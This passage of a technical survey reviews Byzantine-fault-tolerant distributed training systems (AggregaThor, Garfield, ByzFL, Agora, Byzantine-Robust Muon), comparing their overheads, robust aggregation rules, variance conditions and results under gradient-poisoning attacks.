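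Full Byzantine tolerance with several servers took between 1% and 42% longer than crash tolerance on CPUs, and between 0.1% and 22% longer on GPUs. The comparison may understate the extra time. Surviving one crash requires only two servers, but the setup lists the same number for every replicated system, so the crash-tolerant version apparently ran with three or six. With two, it would have sent far fewer messages. On the other hand, its guarantees are weaker than those of Paxos, an agreement protocol that some production systems use against crashes and that Guerraoui and colleagues expect to be slower.

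Three other figures in the paper are easy to confuse:

- **53%** is the cost of protecting the servers as well, compared with one trusted server and Byzantine workers.
- **33%** is the cost of assuming one Byzantine server, from a CPU test that trained ResNet-50 with different numbers of tolerated server faults.
- **22%** is the largest gap between several Byzantine-tolerant servers and the crash-tolerant version on GPUs.

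The first two may describe nearly the same effect. If the 33% is a fall in throughput, each update takes about 50% longer.

### Accuracy, communication and servers

Guerraoui and colleagues drew three general conclusions: Byzantine tolerance lowers accuracy while crash tolerance does not, communication adds more overhead than aggregation, and tolerating Byzantine servers adds more overhead than tolerating Byzantine workers. The percentages come from the 2020 preprint. Guerraoui and colleagues repeated all three conclusions, without numbers, in the abstract of the version published in 2021 at DSN, a conference on dependable computing.

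When Guerraoui and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with PyTorch and GPUs, Garfield's Byzantine-tolerant layouts lost up to 10% of final accuracy, while the crash-tolerant version lost none. The loss was largest for peer-to-peer training on an asynchronous network, where machines may combine outdated models and gradients. But with CifarNet, the 1.75-million-parameter network from AggregaThor's main experiment, all of Garfield's layouts reached almost the same final accuracy as ordinary TensorFlow.

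The paper concludes that the loss becomes obvious only in large deployments. However, the two experiments also differed in their framework, hardware, number of workers and, apparently, aggregation rule. The ResNet-50 run had only 10 workers and assumed that three were Byzantine, so Multi-Krum could average at most five gradients under the 2019 proof. Small models can lose accuracy too: El-Mhamdi and colleagues found a loss of about 5% with ByzSGD on CifarNet itself, and the loss was larger with smaller batches.

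The finding about communication comes from one CPU experiment with ResNet-50. Each step took about 1.6 seconds of computation in every layout. Communication made up 75% to 86% of the overhead, and robust aggregation less than 11%. This seems to contradict Damaskinos and colleagues, who found that aggregation took 27% of AggregaThor's run time with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. They used CifarNet, where aggregation takes a larger share of each step than with ResNet-50, and this explains part of the difference.

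Communication takes much longer than aggregation in Garfield, probably because of the software. Model size does not explain the difference, since both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Garfield's TensorFlow version spends time converting every gradient, which AggregaThor avoids by keeping TensorFlow's own communication. Garfield also reuses distances between gradients to speed up aggregation with Multi-Krum and Bulyan. Replicated servers add more traffic. The network is therefore likely to be the bottleneck in a system like Garfield, but not necessarily in one with a single server, a small model and fast communication.

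The conclusion about servers has firmer support. Declaring more Byzantine workers hardly changed Garfield's throughput, because the number of workers, and so of messages, stayed the same. Declaring more Byzantine servers required more servers, and throughput fell, though by less than half. With Bulyan, however, 18 workers can tolerate at most three Byzantine ones, so tolerating a fourth would require more machines. Even then, an extra worker computes another gradient, which can speed up training, while an extra server repeats work that the other servers already do.

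This extra work does protect training. In separate tests, El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran ByzSGD with one Byzantine server that reversed the model, replaced it with random numbers, set a tenth of its parameters to zero or changed every parameter slightly. Training still reached high accuracy each time. Without attackers, TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer.

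### Comparison with AggregaThor

Guerraoui and colleagues also compared Garfield with AggregaThor, running both on CPUs with one trusted server, CifarNet and the same aggregation rule. Garfield processed more batches per second and reached a higher final accuracy than AggregaThor, which was the only system in the test less accurate than the others.

However, Garfield ran on TensorFlow 2.3 and AggregaThor on version 1.10. Guerraoui and colleagues suspect that the difference in accuracy came from the older version and from Keras, a model-building library that newer versions of TensorFlow include in optimized form. They attribute the higher throughput to both the newer TensorFlow and Garfield's own optimizations. Since both systems used the same rule, the accuracy gap is no evidence that Garfield resists Byzantine workers better. The test also doesn't show that separate graphs are faster than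 a shared one, because a faster TensorFlow could make up for the time Garfield loses to conversions. Garfield's support for PyTorch, GPUs and untrusted servers gives operators better reasons to choose it.

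## Checking whether the protection holds, and what became of the systems

Most experiments with AggregaThor and Garfield measured the overhead of protection when every machine worked correctly. An operator also needs to know whether the protection works, which depends on whether honest gradients are similar enough for the proofs to apply and on what happens under attack.

### The variance condition

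Guerraoui and colleagues extend the noise condition from AggregaThor's proof to other rules:

κ · Δ · s ≤ ‖g‖

As before, ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. The typical error of one honest gradient is s, and κ is any fixed number above 1. The factor Δ depends on the rule, n and f. The table gives Δ for AggregaThor's cluster of 19 workers with f = 4.

| Rule | Δ | Value | Most noise allowed, relative to the true gradient's length |
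|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | √(2 · (n − f + (f·(n − f − 2) + f²·(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))) | 9.6 | 10% |
| Median | √(n − f) | 3.9 | 26% |
| MDA | 2√2 · f / (n − f) | 0.75 | 133% |

Noise falls in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Suppose each worker uses 250 pictures per step, as in AggregaThor's main experiment, and the noise is as large as the true gradient. MDA's condition already holds. The median needs 15 times the batch, or 3,750 pictures per worker. Krum needs 91 times the batch, or about 22,800 pictures, nearly half of CIFAR-10's training set for every worker at every step. When the true gradient shrinks by half, all these batches must grow fourfold.

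MDA looks like by far the best option here, and with 19 workers it has only 3,876 groups to compare. But it selects gradients by overall distance, so it lacks Bulyan's protection for each coordinate. Guerraoui and colleagues give no factor for Bulyan, but it runs Krum or Multi-Krum internally, so it presumably needs a similar condition.

Garfield includes a tool, measure_variance.py, that estimates whether a planned run meets the condition. The operator enters n, f and the batch size. The tool then trains for a few steps, computes a gradient on a huge batch to approximate the true one, and counts how often each rule's inequality holds. The condition is usually easiest to meet in the first steps, so an operator would learn more by repeating the measurement on a partly trained model.

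### Tests with attacks

Guerraoui and colleagues tested their software with two attacks, which they describe as a sanity check. They trained CifarNet for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with 11 workers and three servers, of which one worker and one server were Byzantine. The Byzantine machines sent random numbers in one test and multiplied their gradient or model by −100 in the other. Ordinary PyTorch and the crash-tolerant version failed to learn in both tests, while Garfield with several servers reached normal accuracy.

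Both attacks are easy to stop. Multiplying a gradient by −100 puts it about a hundred times its original length away from the honest ones, so any of Garfield's rules would discard it. The tests show that the software applies its rules correctly on both sides, but they provide little evidence of how well it resists an attacker who tries to stay close to the honest gradients.

Damaskinos and colleagues did not test AggregaThor against such an attacker either, and relied on the estimate of about 10²⁰ operations per step. From 2019 on, other researchers found attacks that need far less computation and degrade both Krum and Bulyan. Garfield contains code for two of these later attacks, *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, but Guerraoui and colleagues report no results for either.

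Rouault addressed the problem in his doctoral thesis under Guerraoui, *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022). He writes in the abstract that flaws in how robust rules were constructed, or in an assumption they share, made them "very vulnerable to attacks in practice". The shared assumption is probably the variance condition. Guerraoui and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules can fail when that condition does not hold.

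### Momentum and mixing

The group's main response was to reduce the noise before the server applies its rule. In 2020, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed that each worker send its momentum, a running average of its gradients, instead of its latest gradient:

new momentum = β · old momentum + (1 − β) · new gradient

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. Momentum was already common in training, but servers normally computed it after combining the gradients, so the aggregation rule still received noisy inputs.

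If β = 0.99 and the model hardly changes between steps, the noise in a worker's momentum is about 14 times smaller than in a single gradient, the same reduction as using a batch about 200 times larger. In the example above, the noise would fall from 100% of the true gradient's length to about 7%, below even Krum's limit. But momentum includes gradients computed for older versions of the model, so it lags behind the true gradient. A larger β brings the honest workers' momentum vectors closer together but increases this lag.

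The 2020 work showed by experiment that momentum helped against two attacks, without explaining why. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, by Sadegh Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and three colleagues, later gave a proof. Earlier proofs for rules such as Krum assumed that the noise vanishes as the true gradient shrinks to zero. The new proof assumes only a fixed upper limit on the noise and standard conditions on training, and it holds whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine.

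They require the distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest vectors to be at most λ times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. A smaller λ means faster training. For 19 workers with f = 4, their formulas give a λ of 0.53 for MDA, 2.2 for their variant of Krum and 4.9 for the median, while no rule can achieve less than 0.27. MDA is again the best of the three, but Krum ranks above the median here and below it under Garfield's condition, so neither formula alone is a sound basis for choosing between those two.

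The proof does not cover Bulyan, and its guarantee amounts to weak resilience.

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran far more demanding experiments than Garfield's, with over 1,500 runs on three sets of small images and four attacks. In the main results, five of the 15 or 25 workers were Byzantine. With momentum set to β = 0.99, every rule that satisfied the λ condition reached about the same accuracy as training without attackers. Without momentum, some attacks seriously reduced accuracy. Momentum alone was not enough, since one rule that fails the condition did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

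Momentum averages out the randomness of batches, but not lasting differences between workers' data. A children's hospital, for example, would send unusual gradients at every step. In *ByzFL*, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn that robust rules can treat such honest contributions as outliers and discard them.

Youssef Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing as a remedy in 2023. Before applying its rule, the server replaces each gradient with the average of that gradient and its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours. For the five workers who sent 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −20, with f = 1, each honest value's three nearest neighbours are the other honest values, so all four become 1.075. The Byzantine value becomes −4.275. Krum then returns 1.075, the exact honest average, whereas it returned 1.0 without mixing. Real gradients rarely separate so clearly, and a careful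 attacker would stay close enough to enter some of the averages. Farhadkhani and colleagues also point out that when honest workers' data differ, no rule can protect well unless the data overlap to some extent.

### ByzFL

By 2025 the group had moved from networked systems to a simulator called ByzFL. This Python library tests robust federated learning, in which workers keep their data and send only updates to a trusted server. González and colleagues built it because most studies in the field used custom code, with different assumptions, attacks and measures of success, which made methods hard to compare. AggregaThor and Garfield are also hard to compare, because their tests used different faults, models and numbers of workers.

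A user describes an experiment in one configuration file. ByzFL then creates honest and Byzantine workers, divides the data among them as evenly as the user wants, and trains the model under each chosen attack. For two of the attacks, it can also search for the strength that pushes the aggregation rule's output furthest from the honest workers' average.

A small example in the library's documentation shows how much harm can remain. Three honest workers send 1, 4 and 7 for one coordinate, and a Byzantine worker sends their average with the sign reversed, −4. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. Here f is 1, so it drops −4 and 7 and returns 2.5. This limits the damage, but the result is still well below the honest average of 4.

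To compare rules, ByzFL records the highest test accuracy that training reaches under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. This prevents a rule from looking good because it resists just one attack. In an example from González and colleagues, the trimmed mean held up well against one of three attacks and did worse against the others. But the measure covers only the attacks the user has chosen, and it can overstate how well a rule protects against those. A model that peaks at 80% accuracy under an attack and then collapses to 20% scores 80%, although an operator might not know when to stop training.

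ByzFL is useful for choosing an aggregation rule, while Garfield and AggregaThor also show what happens when real machines run it. As a simulator with a trusted server, ByzFL cannot reveal a back door like the one in TensorFlow's shared graph, a worker that stalls training by sending nothing, or the time that replicated servers spend exchanging models. An operator would need both kinds of test. The rules that González and colleagues list do not include Bulyan, which Guerraoui and colleagues recommended for large models.

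### The state of the code

Damaskinos and colleagues published AggregaThor under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. ByzFL's code is also public. Neither the AggregaThor paper nor the Garfield paper reports a deployment outside research machines.

The website of C4DT, EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, has pages on all three projects. The Garfield page includes a demonstration but lists the centre's support as "retired" and the laboratory's as "unknown". For AggregaThor and *ByzFL*, the labels are "inactive" and "unknown". C4DT last edited the Garfield and AggregaThor pages in March 2024, and the *ByzFL* page is from March 2026. The labels don't show how many people use the software, but anyone who adopts AggregaThor or Garfield should expect to maintain it alone, which for AggregaThor means maintaining a patched copy of TensorFlow 1.10.

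### Faults in large training runs

Faults are common in large training runs, but operators mostly handle them by finding the broken machine and restarting. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 graphics processors, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty processors or memory. Operators save the model often, keep spare machines ready and use software that detects failures and restarts the job from the last saved copy.

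*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach at a larger scale. It reports that clusters of 100,000 processors have more than 3,000 interruptions a week. ByteRobust, an existing system for runs on such clusters, checks for machines that behave differently from the others or show no activity, and restarts the whole job. The paper's own system is for reinforcement learning, where some machines generate answers and others train the model on them, and it restarts only the group that failed. In a test on 256 processors with frequent artificial failures, it spent over 80% of the time on useful training, compared with 60% for ByteRobust.

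The new system provides crash tolerance. It flags a training machine as suspect when its processor has been idle for five minutes, so it would miss a machine that computes wrong numbers at full speed. Chen, Zhong and colleagues leave such silent errors to specialized detectors that an operator could add.

Restarting makes sense for a company that owns its machines and has little reason to suspect sabotage. Robust rules also fit these runs poorly. Krum, for example, needs several complete gradients to compare, but the Llama 3 run split the model and individual calculations across machines as well as the data. Only copies of the model that worked on different data would produce comparable gradients, and one broken processor could spoil a whole copy's gradient.

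### Training with strangers' computers

AggregaThor's threat model fits open training runs better, because anyone can contribute a machine to them. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters this way in 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Agora's main defence is to control who gets in:

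1. A central service checks each machine's hardware and connection, and verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the software.
2. The service gives the machine a signed credential, which other machines check before they communicate with it.
3. The credential soon expires, so the operator can expel a contributor by refusing to renew it.

Agora also limits what an admitted machine can do. Each contributor holds only one section of the model, never the first or last. Only Pluralis's own machines compute the regular average of parameters across machines that hold the same section. Contributors send their values and receive the result.

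Agora does not use a robust rule to average contributions. It weights each one by the number of examples the machine has processed and adds them up, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can control this kind of linear combination. Machines shut themselves down if they find invalid values in their gradients, but wrong values that look normal would enter the average. Agora's security therefore depends heavily on verifying the software that runs on other people's computers. Avraham and colleagues injected faults into the averaging step by removing machines partway through, which tests whether the system tolerates departures but not whether it tolerates false values.

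Robust aggregation on a similar scale is still at the research stage. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate median without a server by arranging the participants in a tree of small committees. Each machine's traffic grows far more slowly with the size of the network than in Garfield's peer-to-peer layout, and the experiments covered up to a million participants. The protocol tolerates Byzantine behaviour from less than a quarter of the participants and hides individual contributions.

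### Byzantine-Robust Muon

A further obstacle is that researchers mostly studied robust rules with plain gradient descent when AggregaThor and Garfield appeared, whereas language models need other optimizers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) adapts the approach to Muon, a recent optimizer that treats the update to each layer as a matrix and rescales it to have equal strength in all its main directions. Workers send their momentum, as Guerraoui's group proposed, and the server combines the vectors with a robust rule before applying Muon's rescaling. The rescaling fixes the size of each step, so a Byzantine worker that influences the combined vector can change the direction of the update but cannot make it huge.

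In the main tests, five of 25 simulated workers were Byzantine and the workers' data differed strongly. An image classifier trained with Muon reached 74% accuracy under an attack that adapts to the honest updates, compared with 41% for the next best method and 88% for Muon without an attack. Accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell more, from 72% to 25%.

The results also show that momentum does not always help. Under the same attack, accuracy was 73% without momentum, 83% with β = 0.7, 74% with β = 0.9 and 51% with β = 0.97. Farhadkhani and colleagues had their best-known results with β = 0.99, so an operator needs to tune β for the optimizer and the attack instead of copying their value.

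Malinovsky and colleagues also compared their robust rule, an approximate geometric median, with plain averaging. Under the milder attacks, averaging matched or beat the robust rule in all twelve comparisons. They then let the attacker try four candidate messages against the robust rule and send the most harmful. Accuracy fell from 89% to 10% with averaging and from 88% to 37% with the robust rule. Testing only weak attacks can therefore make protection look unnecessary, even though it limits the damage from stronger ones.

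The same work includes a test on a language model, with seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 1.88 to 1.94 under the most damaging attack tested. The model had 38 million parameters, less than a two-hundredth as many as Agora's. Malinovsky and colleagues also caution that tests on simulated workers do not guarantee security in a real deployment.
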